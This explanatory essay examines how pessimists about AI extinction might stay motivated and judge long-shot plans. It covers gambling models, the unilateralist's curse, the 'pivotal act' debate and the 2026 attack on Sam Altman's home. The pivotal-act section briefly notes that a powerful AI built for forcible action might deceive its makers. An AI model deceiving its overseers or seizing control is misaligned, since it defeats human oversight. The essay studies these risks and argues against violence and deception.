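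Ladish's alternative, "play to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is an unlikely event that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player has 40 cards left in the deck, will lose unless they win next turn, and can win only by drawing one of two particular cards, which has a 5% chance of happening. The player should set up their position as if one of those cards were coming, because otherwise they lose whatever they do. A player who instead tries to limit the damage will almost always lose.

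Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's in a different mood. A search for "dying with dignity" mostly turns up results about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and Ladish pictures such a patient as peaceful but no longer fighting. A card player who is far behind knows the odds but keeps looking for a way to win. Ladish also wants to keep hope, and finds that thinking about a glorious future makes it easier to get up in the morning.

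Playing to one's outs could mean spending most of the time looking for them, for instance by searching for new alignment ideas or talented researchers. Ladish also thinks it is legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan while doubting that the other parts will work out but, like Yudkowsky, advises against assuming the whole plan will work.

The strongest criticism is that nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, whereas card players can often work out their outs. Suppose someone knows of one out with a 1% chance, and outs they have never thought of add another 3%. A drastic plan doubles the known chance to 2% but turns so many people against each other that it halves the unknown chance to 1.5%. Humanity's total chance has fallen from 4% to 3.5%, but the person behind the plan thinks it has doubled. One critic therefore suggested that anyone who adopts the phrase should first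 imagine someone screaming at them, again and again, that they will never know all their outs.

Ladish accepted that finding outs is very hard and didn't know of any. But Ladish thought a shortage of good plans was a bigger problem than an excess of dangerous ones, and that Yudkowsky's constant criticism was making the shortage worse. A leading alignment researcher had just told Ladish that the criticism had hurt their motivation. The critic replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few readers who misunderstood the phrase could outweigh many who understood it. Another commenter worried that a hundred people playing to their own outs would often work at cross-purposes.

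The two attitudes may suit different times. Bensinger needed a period of mourning and acceptance, which he remembers most clearly from October 2017, but he didn't think that mood was right for daily work. He expected many people who had absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings to do better work if they then thought in terms of outs. The entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg gave the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez similar advice. By acceptance, he means that people stop mentally resisting the facts so that they can act on them. His example is also a patient who will probably die, but this one accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them.

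### Turner's case against dignity points

The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed, but still thinks dignity points are a bad way to motivate people like himself. He imagines his mother starving inside a locked vault that he is unlikely to open in time. He could search for dignified plans, which would help if the installers had made a mistake with the door, or for plans that get her out. Turner thinks he can look for a way to get her out without forgetting the odds, and that doing so is also more likely to turn up the dignified plans.

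He supports this with an older essay by Yudkowsky, *Trying to Try*. Someone who wants only to do their best with the resources available can easily convince themselves that they have, because the first plan they think of will seem good enough and whatever effort they feel like making will seem to be all they have. For example, a person who wants a million dollars but is satisfied with having tried can buy a lottery ticket, and only someone who really wants the money will keep looking for a better plan.

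By Yudkowsky's definition, a plan earns dignity only if it improves the chance of survival, so effort alone doesn't count. But people award dignity to their own plans, and nobody can check whether a project raised that chance from 0.01% to 0.02%. Giving credit for such tiny gains makes it easier to keep going, but also to settle for a mediocre plan.

Turner would rather change his psychology. He points out that feelings are not beliefs, so a person can expect to lose and still feel strong and work as hard as they can without burning out. But he recommends much the same preparation as Yudkowsky. He wants the field to list possible miracles and what each would require, and to train researchers with the range of skills those miracles would need. He would tell newcomers that they probably won't save the world, and would advise them to master deep learning.

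*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* passes on Greenblatt's idea of keeping the original goal and looking at its expected value. Even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard to save it may be worth as much, on average, as saving a whole planetary civilisation. A person who gets bad news should feel it and then keep choosing the best option. But a single career has that much expected value only if future generations are counted, because at very low odds it saves few of the people alive today in expectation.

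### Surviving without a competent effort

All of these attitudes are for people who think humanity needs a miracle, or at least a far better effort than it is making. Karnofsky disputes that view in *Success without dignity* (2023). He describes how humanity could avoid an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the fields working on the problem stop growing and make no surprising discoveries, and he puts the chance of avoiding one in that future above 10%.

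The first AI systems with roughly human abilities might turn out to be easy to align. Companies could help by training some systems to look for danger in others, or by testing them hard for bad behaviour, and they might do this just to avoid lawsuits. If most of these systems were safe, the safe ones could do large amounts of safety research and help convince governments that more advanced systems were dangerous.

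Karnofsky considers three main objections. AI systems might become much more capable than their supervisors too quickly, even human-level systems might be hard to build without dangerous goals of their own, and a few unsafe systems might do enormous damage despite being outnumbered. He thinks each is plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. Someone can think each objection is probably wrong and still be very worried. If each had a 49% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 13%. This is not an estimate of his overall view, because humanity might still survive if one of them were right.

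One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened. In 2023 the most capable models learned mainly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a system for good results. He thought this was relatively favourable for safety and guessed that the situation would get worse. Companies have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning.

He also argues more generally that successful human projects usually look messy up close. He cites the eradication of smallpox, and points out that a bed net full of holes may still prevent malaria. Pessimists can reply that holes matter more when someone is looking for them, as a hostile superintelligence would be.

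People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value buying time and supporting brilliant researchers. If Karnofsky is right, many kinds of ordinary work are useful too, such as communicating well and earning a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that the belief that we need a miracle appeals partly to people who dislike that sort of work. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the odds.

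### Evidence from climate messages

AI_WAIFU and Ladish both predict that a gloomy message makes people work less. Researchers have tested similar claims about climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also measured effort by letting people complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task. For each completed page, the project paid to plant a tree.

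The gloomy messages increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But they reduced the number of pages people completed, and they lowered support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change. None of the eleven exercises led people to complete more pages than the control group.

This looks like evidence that gloom makes people talk more and work less, possibly because of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because the problem seems too big for them to affect. But the exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. After adjusting for the time taken, the researchers still found that some exercises reduced effort, while five others appeared to increase it.

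In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) found that a grim picture can also motivate people. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group that did none. People who imagined themselves living in a bad future that climate action could have prevented showed the largest increase in intentions to act, and also reported more fear and anger. People who imagined themselves in a good future brought about by climate action showed no clear increase in intentions to act.

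The bad-future exercise didn't make people think climate action would have a bigger impact. Learning about the carbon savings from various actions did, but it didn't increase their intentions to act. This fits the hope that people can become more willing to work without becoming more optimistic about the results. However, all the participants already believed in climate change, and Sinclair and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The difference matters because writing a letter for a child to read in the future increased intentions in this experiment but reduced tree planting in the 63-country one.

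Neither experiment comes close to the situation of a pessimist about AI. The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on an exercise, whereas an alignment researcher may live with a bleak forecast for years. Nobody told the participants that they would almost certainly fail, and the bad future that motivated people most was preventable. At most, the results suggest that frightening messages may be better at getting people to pass on a warning than to do tedious work. There is also reason to distrust confident predictions about which slogan will motivate people, since in a linked experiment neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict how the exercises would affect tree planting.

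### Yudkowsky's advice in 2025, and other writers'

MIRI never required anyone to adopt the "death with dignity" framing, so it had no policy to withdraw. In December 2025, Yudkowsky published *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which describes how he copes. It doesn't mention dignity points or suggest dying with dignity as a goal. The word "dignity" appears only in his remark that going insane because the world is ending would be beneath his dignity.

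He gives three reasons for staying sane. As an author, he finds the character who goes mad as the end approaches a cliché, and he refuses to act like one. He also reminds himself that the end of the world is not a story about him. Finally, he has decided to stay sane, and he does so by refusing to tell himself that a breakdown would be the natural response.

He explains this decision with a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and doesn't raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up. He wants to influence what he does without believing anything false. He changed the goal in 2022 for the same reason, but this time he is changing his psychology. He warns that his methods probably won't work for others, who should find their own.

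Other writers have looked for ways to keep working that don't depend on expecting success. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* treats what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel as four separate questions, so that a grim answer to one need not settle the rest. *Solemn Courage* (2026) describes its author's doubt, while writing, that anyone will listen. The doubt sometimes lifts even though the danger is as great as before, because the author cares about the outcome but doesn't rely on it for the motivation to write.

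## Long-shot plans and what their failure costs

One argument draws pessimists towards long shots, plans with a small chance of a large improvement that may also do damage if they fail. On this view, if the assumption behind a plan is false, everyone will die anyway, so the plan's inventor should act as if the assumption were true. Yudkowsky answers this argument in his 2022 post, where an imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to ignore the evidence that it won't work.

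### "We die anyway"

Part of the argument is right. Suppose a scheme can work only if AI progress turns out to be slow, and there is a 10% chance of that. Humanity's overall chance of survival is

(10% × the chance if progress is slow) + (90% × the chance if progress is fast).

If nobody survives fast AI progress whatever they do, the best plan is the one that does best when progress is slow, even though progress will probably be fast. A card player who "plays to their outs" reasons the same way. They choose the play that wins if the right card comes, even if they don't expect it to.

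The argument fails if humanity might survive fast progress and the scheme would make survival less likely, for instance by using up money and goodwill that other projects need.

| Plan | Chance if progress is slow | Chance if progress is fast | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Everything on the scheme | 30% | 1% | 3.9% |

Here the scheme triples the chance of survival under slow progress, a gain of twenty percentage points, but lowers the chance under fast progress by three points. Fast progress is likely enough that the overall chance falls. If neither plan had any chance under fast progress, the scheme would have raised the overall chance from 1% to 3%.

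One way to test the argument is to ask how likely the assumption is to have been true if humanity survives. With ordinary work, humanity has a 4.6% chance of surviving, and only one percentage point of that comes from cases where progress is slow. So if humanity survives, the chance that progress was slow is about 22%. The claim that we all die unless progress is slow would be true only if that chance were 100%.

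Yudkowsky's main reply follows from his advice to prepare for surprises of any kind. Some good surprise is much more likely than the specific one a plan needs, and people who have planned only for that one are poorly prepared to use any other.

Yudkowsky also warns that assumptions pile up. People who make one comfortable assumption keep running into unpleasant facts, and each time they say that if this is true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it isn't. Three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each have only a 0.1% chance of all being true. Even if a scheme had a 50% chance of working in that case, it would add only 0.05 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. A dull project that added 0.1 points without any of the assumptions would help twice as much. Yudkowsky says that if expected value ever justified betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person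 could do it only once, and that people who reason this way usually don't count how often they have done it.

Almost any plan for surviving superintelligence needs several things to go right, so that alone is not a reason to reject one. One assumption holding can also make another more likely. For example, a government willing to stop AI development might well pay for safety research too. But if the first of three assumptions has a 10% chance, and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three holding is still only 2.5%. It is a mistake to plan as if the assumptions hold without calculating this combined chance.

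Yudkowsky also distrusts the individual estimates, because he expects most surprises in AI alignment to be bad. If a scheme looked certain to work in theory, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and if it looked 40% likely to work, he would give it no chance. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every project in the field, and he offers no data for the figures. It is more believable as a warning that inventors' estimates are usually too high. He adds that people who dismiss objections about flaws in their schemes with "we're doomed anyway" never fix those flaws, so their schemes often do harm.

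### The break-even rule

How much harm a long shot can do and still be worth trying depends on how much hope there is to lose. Suppose humanity's present chance of survival is p. A gamble saves everyone with probability q, destroys whatever chance was left with probability r, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of survival after deciding to gamble is

q + (1 − q − r)p.

This is greater than p only if q is greater than (q + r)p, which means that

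p < q/(q + r).

If a gamble has a 1% chance of saving everyone and a 10% chance of destroying the remaining hope, it raises the overall chance of survival only if that chance would otherwise be below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

| Present chance of survival | Chance with the gamble | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | −4.5 |
| 20% | 18.8% | −1.2 |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 2% | 2.8% | +0.8 |
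| 0.1% | 1.1% | +1.0 |

If humanity has a 50% chance of survival, a plan with a one-in-ten risk of eliminating that chance lowers it by five percentage points. For someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, the same risk lowers it by only a hundredth of a point, so they have almost no reason to care how dangerous the plan is. Even a plan with a 1% chance of saving everyone and a 99% chance of finishing humanity off would look rational to them, since it would raise the chance of survival tenfold.

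A gamble that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 1.1% gains about three and a half bits, so it would be very dignified by Yudkowsky's definition. His case against such gambles therefore has to rest on the claim that their real chance of working is below 1%.

The rule is less reckless for someone who allows for being wrong. Only the average value of p matters, so someone unsure of p should average over its possible values before applying the rule. Suppose someone's analysis gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, but they think there is one chance in five that Irving's 50% is right. Their overall estimate is 10.4%, which is above the threshold, so they should refuse the gamble. Giving Irving's figure any weight above about 17% changes the decision, provided the gamble's chances are the same on both views.

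### Bold play

A well-known theorem seems to support desperate gambles. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage imagined a debtor in a casino. In Shepp's (2009) retelling, the mafia will kill the debtor for failing to repay the whole debt, and the casino's odds favour the house. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg 2004) states the result for even-money bets that the gambler wins less than half the time. The gambler has the best chance of reaching a target sum by staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage called this bold play.

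The difference can be large. Suppose the debtor has $10, needs $80, and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. Bold play has a 10.6% chance of success, because it must win the first three bets. Betting a dollar at a time has a 0.04% chance, by the formula in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*. Each bet loses money on average, so a long series of small bets almost always ruins the player. The advice reverses when the odds favour the gambler. If each bet had a 55% chance of winning, one-dollar bets would reach $80 about 87% of the time, and bold play only 17% of the time.

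The debtor's position differs from that of pessimists, though they may see themselves in it because they too think that time is against them and that falling just short is worth nothing. The debtor has no hope outside the casino, so losing a bet can't destroy any other chance of being saved. This makes p zero in the break-even rule, so any gamble with some chance of success is worth taking. The debtor also knows the odds exactly and stakes nobody else's money.

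Even within the casino, bold play is not always best. Siegrist shows that other strategies do just as well in the original game. For example, a gambler who has five eighths of the target can start by staking one eighth, instead of the three eighths that bold play requires, and have the same chance of reaching it. If the casino limits the stakes, bold play can be worse than betting slightly less, and Schweinsberg proved that this happens whenever the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* reports that Chen, Shepp and Zame were surprised to find that bold play can also stop being best for a debtor whose debt grows with every bet, even though such a debtor might seem to have more reason to hurry.

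### Gambling for resurrection

The S-shaped success curve also favours risk when the chance of success is low. Starting from a 1% chance of survival, a gamble that is equally likely to add three bits or take three away leads to either 7.5% or 0.1%, for an average of 3.8%. Starting from 99%, the same gamble lowers the chance to an average of 96.2%.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) derives a curve of the same shape for political leaders at war. In the model, leaders care only about staying in office, and they keep more of their supporters when the war goes better. A leader who is winning avoids risks, while one about to lose office gains from a gamble even if it doesn't improve the expected outcome of the war, because a worse defeat would leave the leader no worse off.

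In the winter of 1916–17, Germany's leaders thought they could not win the First World War by ordinary means. They also believed that a peace without large gains would bring down the monarchy, because they had refused political reform and needed to reward the public in some other way. On 9 January 1917 they chose unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States declared war three months later, and the Kaiser abdicated in November 1918.

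*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) describes a leader who continues a failing war that a well-informed public would end, because ending it would mean losing office. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". Voters remove leaders who do badly partly to discourage reckless wars, but the threat of removal also keeps a losing leader fighting.

These leaders gambled with other people's lives because they themselves had little left to lose. A pessimist who expects extinction is in a different position, since everybody loses if humanity dies out. But if humanity's prospects are better than the pessimist believes, the pessimist's gamble also puts other people at risk of losing a valuable future that the pessimist assumes is already lost.

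People can also gamble too late. In ice hockey, a losing team may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* reports a study by Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown, who found that this less than doubles the team's chance of scoring and nearly quadruples its opponent's. A team one goal behind should still do it with 5 minutes 40 seconds left, and a team two goals behind with 11 minutes 40 seconds left. Coaches usually wait until about the last minute. Asness and Brown think coaches do this to protect their reputations, because an early gamble that fails looks foolish. Pessimists may likewise stick to respectable projects for too long. But Asness and Brown could estimate the odds from a full season of games, and a team that loses can play again.

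### Overrated chances

Nobody has such data on ways to survive superintelligence, and the break-even rule is very sensitive to the chance of success. If the gamble thought to have a 1% chance of saving everyone really has a 0.001% chance, the threshold falls from 9.1% to 0.01%. Someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 0.1% would expect the gamble to raise it to 1.1%, but the gamble would actually lower it to 0.09%.

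When p is small, the rule is roughly to gamble if q is greater than r × p. With a 0.1% chance of survival (p) and a 10% risk of destroying it (r), the gamble needs more than about a one in ten thousand chance of working (q). Anyone using the rule therefore has to be able to tell a one-in-a-thousand plan from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand plan. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a user who favoured drastic measures to buy time conceded that the odds were low and admitted to not being well calibrated on probabilities below 1%. Another user summarised Yudkowsky as saying that people who think they are slightly improving the odds are often making them worse.

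The way people choose schemes adds to the error. Someone who picks the most promising of a hundred ideas will tend to pick one they have overrated, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item's value. The problem gets worse when many people are choosing.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take a certain action alone. Each member estimates the action's value, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

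Suppose an action's true value is −1, so it does harm, and people's errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of overestimating the value enough to act. The chance that at least one person in a group of N does is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 29% for two people, about 50% for four and 82% for ten. The group acts too often even though nobody in it is selfish or biased, because the person who overestimates the value most decides for everyone.

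Pessimists also disagree about humanity's present chances, so the most despairing person is likely to act first. The five MIRI researchers in Bensinger's survey gave risk estimates that imply chances of 34, 30, 30, 4 and 2%. Suppose five people with those estimates could each take the gamble with the 9.1% threshold without the others' agreement. Three would refuse and two would accept, so it would happen. If they voted, the gamble would lose three to two, and if they pooled their views, they would also turn it down, because their average estimate is 20%.

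One remedy is for each person to judge the action's likely value given that everyone else who could take it has chosen not to. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate should be before they act on it. The threshold is zero for a person alone, 0.54 when there are two people, and 1 when there are four, which is as large as the typical error.

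People can also share their evidence, hold a vote, or defer to laws and institutions. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support this advice. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies may have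 been so hostile to dissent that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of dissent.

History is also a poor guide to last-chance gambles. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, but they ruined large areas of farmland. Australia survived the mistake and could learn from it. If a gamble with humanity's last chance failed, nobody would be left to learn from it, so the benefits of past dissent are little help in deciding whether to take such a gamble.

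The curse can also work against caution. If an agreement needs everybody's consent, the party that thinks worst of it can block it alone. A treaty to halt AI would face this danger if every country had to sign it.

### When failure hurts others, or leads to something worse than death

A failed plan can do damage even if it kills no one. If a small group tries something extreme in the name of AI safety, the public may stop listening to everyone else who works on it. Under the break-even rule, an attempt that is certain to reduce the other projects' chance of success by a tenth is about as bad as one with a 10% risk of ruining them completely. The losses also accumulate across groups. If the chance of survival is 5% and ten groups each make an attempt with a negligible chance of success and a 10% risk of eliminating whatever chance remains, it falls to about 1.7%.

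The damage a failed long-shot plan does depends on how good humanity's chances were before it was tried. Someone who puts those chances at one in a million will think there is almost nothing for a failure to damage.

That isn't true of outcomes worse than extinction. An AI whose makers have only half succeeded in getting it to care about people might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Suppose survival has a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and such an outcome a value of −c. If the gamble adds a probability w of that outcome, it is worth taking only if

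q − (q + r)p > w × c.

As p approaches zero, the left side approaches q, but the right side stays the same. Suppose the terrible outcome is ten times as bad as survival is good, and the gamble has a 1% chance of saving everyone. Even someone with no other hope should refuse the gamble if it adds more than a 0.1% chance of the terrible outcome. If the real chance of success is 0.001%, the limit falls to 0.0001%, or one in a million.

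People disagree about how bad such outcomes would be, and some may deny that anything is worse than extinction. The present course could also lead to these outcomes, so a gamble might reduce the risk. But someone who takes them seriously can't say there is nothing left to lose. One user in the 2022 discussion feared that people terrified of dying would risk condemning everyone to something worse, and would grow more reckless as the end came closer.

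Another user there asked about "Hail Mary" strategies, named after the desperate long pass that a losing team throws at the end of an American football game. Someone replied that they were much more cheerful about long shots that wouldn't "explode" if they failed and ruin futures that still had hope.

In the break-even rule, a plan whose failure can't hurt other people's work has an r of zero. The threshold is then 100%, so the plan improves humanity's chances however good or bad they already are. An optimist and a pessimist can agree to try it without knowing whether its chance of success is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Judging whether a failure would do that kind of harm is usually easier than estimating a tiny chance of success.

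One person in the discussion proposed running for office in a small district on a platform of not building dangerous AI. They wanted to try one or two districts for a month or two each, so a failure would take up at most four months. Human enhancement also came up, and the reply was that there probably wouldn't be time for it but that people should start anyway.

The test should also include what a plan uses, because even a harmless failure may use up scarce resources. A plan that takes the best researchers away from more promising work lowers humanity's chances even if its failure does no direct damage.

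### The dispute over pivotal acts

The most serious dispute among pessimists about last-resort plans concerns "pivotal acts". Broadly, a pivotal act is any action that makes a good outcome drastically more likely, such as using a limited AI to run copies of fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed. In the controversial kind, one actor uses a powerful AI to forcibly prevent everyone else from building dangerous ones.

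In 2022, Yudkowsky expected that once one group learned to build an AI that could destroy the world, others would be able to do the same within three months to two years. Even if the first group was careful, somebody would have to stop all the others to save humanity. He knew of no way to do this without AI, and thought that if people could, they could do it already. He also thought that an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to do it. He concluded that the first group would need a powerful AI, aligned well enough to carry out one drastic act without killing everybody.

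Eliezer Yudkowsky's shorthand for an act on the scale he thought necessary was "burn all GPUs", meaning the chips companies use to train and run AI. He contrasted it with more acceptable ideas, such as using AI to improve public debate, which he thought would not stop the next company from destroying the world six months later.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that it isn't enough for one group to be careful. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he argues that an AI company does harm merely by planning a pivotal act. It has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions will then be reluctant to work with the company, and as it grows, its own staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear an attack and race to build powerful AI first, taking more risks. If the company does build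 one, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop it, and the AI might be deceiving its makers.

Critch also thinks the argument doesn't show that the first company to build a powerful AI must stop dangerous projects alone, even if somebody must stop them. Long before it builds one, the company will probably have systems that can do surprising things. It can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch supports developing ways to shut down an out-of-control AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to use them.

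In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example is an "immune system" for the world's computers that would detect rogue AI and shut down the machines running it. He argues that building such a system piece by piece would frighten people less and wouldn't require anyone to change the whole world at once, though he doesn't promise that the necessary cooperation will happen.

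Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. His questions are fair, since they apply to any system that shuts down computers worldwide, whether one actor builds it or fifty do.

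Commenters under Critch's first essay identified the main disagreement. One said that supporters of pivotal acts are just much more pessimistic about persuading the world's institutions, not committing a fallacy, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another thought most supporters would admit a pivotal act will probably fail, but consider regulation even less likely to work.

Under the break-even rule, whether a long-shot plan is worth trying depends on humanity's chances without it. Suppose a company's plan has a 1% chance of working, but the fear and racing it causes reduce humanity's other chances by a fifth. If those chances were 5%, they would fall by one percentage point, which cancels the gain from the plan. If they were 0.5%, they would fall by only a tenth of a point, and the plan would look well worth trying. So two people can agree about all the harm Critch describes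 and still disagree about the plan, because only one of them expects governments to act.

But pessimists have their own reason to doubt the 1%. A pivotal act of this kind requires a powerful AI that does what its makers want, and most of them are pessimists because they think nobody knows how to build one. If the company gets the alignment wrong, its AI may be the one that destroys the world. Despair about alignment therefore weakens the case for a pivotal act, which rests partly on despair about governments.

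The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2025 leaves stopping AI projects to governments. It would still require force against anyone who refused to comply, but it wouldn't depend on first building an aligned superintelligence, and no company would have to prepare to attack its rivals.

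## Refusing unethical acts when all seems lost

The break-even rule counts only humanity's chance of survival. Someone who puts that chance near zero can't use the rule to reject a plan for involving fraud, sabotage or killing, because by their estimate the plan could hardly lower the chance further. Yudkowsky rejects such plans anyway. He explained why in his 2022 post, and wrote about it again at much greater length after an attack on the head of an AI company in April 2026.

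### "Not for sale at the price point of failure"

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no extreme and unethical act open to anyone would save the world. A person who committed one would give up their ethics, and everybody would die anyway. Even people willing to give up their ethics for a large enough benefit, he said, shouldn't do it for so little. He granted that there might be something to debate if breaking one's ethics really would save the world.

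Yudkowsky concludes that his pessimism makes him relatively safe to be around. An optimist might talk himself into a terrible act to save everyone, but Yudkowsky expects the next such scheme to fail like the last one. He compares people who fall for these schemes to film villains whose grand plans the audience can see will go wrong. But he tells readers not to take this as a promise. He expects to behave well because he doesn't expect any unethical option to be worth taking.

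The imaginary questioner in the post keeps proposing lies, such as exaggerating the hope to supporters so that the cause has plenty of money if a real chance appears. Yudkowsky objects to this, as he does to lies that keep people calm, because nobody could rely on what the liars said.

Suppose a group announces that it has a promising plan in 90% of the cases where it has one and 5% of the cases where it doesn't. A government that thought there was a 2% chance the group had one should raise that to 27% on hearing the announcement. If the group makes the announcement 90% of the time whether or not it has a promising plan, to keep donations coming, the government should stay at 2%. The group has more money, but its announcement can't convince the government even when the plan is good.

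This argument against lying is strong if people discover the lie. A lie that nobody discovers may just bring in money, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence on how often people discover such lies. He adds that people willing to deceive others for their own good have mostly lost touch with reality. If so, even their secret lies would do harm, but this is a guess about their character.

### Three reasons to refuse

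The argument for refusing unethical acts mixes three claims: unethical acts won't save the world, people are bad at judging when such acts would, and some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. These claims lead to different conclusions only in hard cases.

| Claim | The act can't work | The act seems likely to work | The act is certain to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such acts don't work | Refuse | No clear answer | No reason to refuse |
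| People misjudge when they would | Refuse | Refuse | No reason to refuse, but nobody can be this certain |
| Some acts are wrong regardless | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Philosophers call the third view deontology and contrast it with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky writes of not violating one's deontology, but nearly all his reasoning there is about results.

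Yudkowsky's example of misjudgment is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people immediately think of insurance costs, the risk of arrest and what happens to trust if everyone with a good cause does the same. Others count only the benefit to the poor as a consequence, and treat the drawbacks as objections to consequentialism even though they are consequences too. Yudkowsky tells this second group to stop calculating and go by their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour. When the questioner protests that nobody in the audience would rob a bank, Yudkowsky replies that the questioner has just proposed the same thing with different details.

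People who overlook consequences don't know they are doing it, so anyone who reads this advice can decide it is meant for someone else.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas the same day. Nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and local prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder and attempted arson. Federal prosecutors brought explosives and weapons charges and allege that he carried a document calling for the killing of AI executives, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis,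 according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The man had been in contact with two protest groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns all violence and says that he joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI, a smaller group that favours civil disobedience, said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and posted nothing more. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, also reports that in late 2025, before the attack, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of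 Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year and has always been nonviolent.

People across the field condemned the April attack, but for different reasons. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Soares gave a tactical reason, writing that killing for a cause makes leaders feel like cowards giving in to terrorists if they support that cause, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. *You can't trust violence*, whose author had warned AI companies about the Stop AI co-founder, predicts that attacks will discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Attacks might also lead governments to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation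 harder.

### Do predictions of doom invite violence?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley blamed AI's critics for inspiring the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed the protest groups, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if someone goes to extremes while people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence.

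Pessimists themselves believe that people are bad at judging when breaking the rules would help. If they are right, a message that everyone is about to die will reach some people who judge very badly, so pessimists can't easily dismiss this risk. Yudkowsky partly admitted this in 2022, when he was asked about self-described fans who seemed less safe to be around than he was. He said he had failed to teach them whatever it was he knew.

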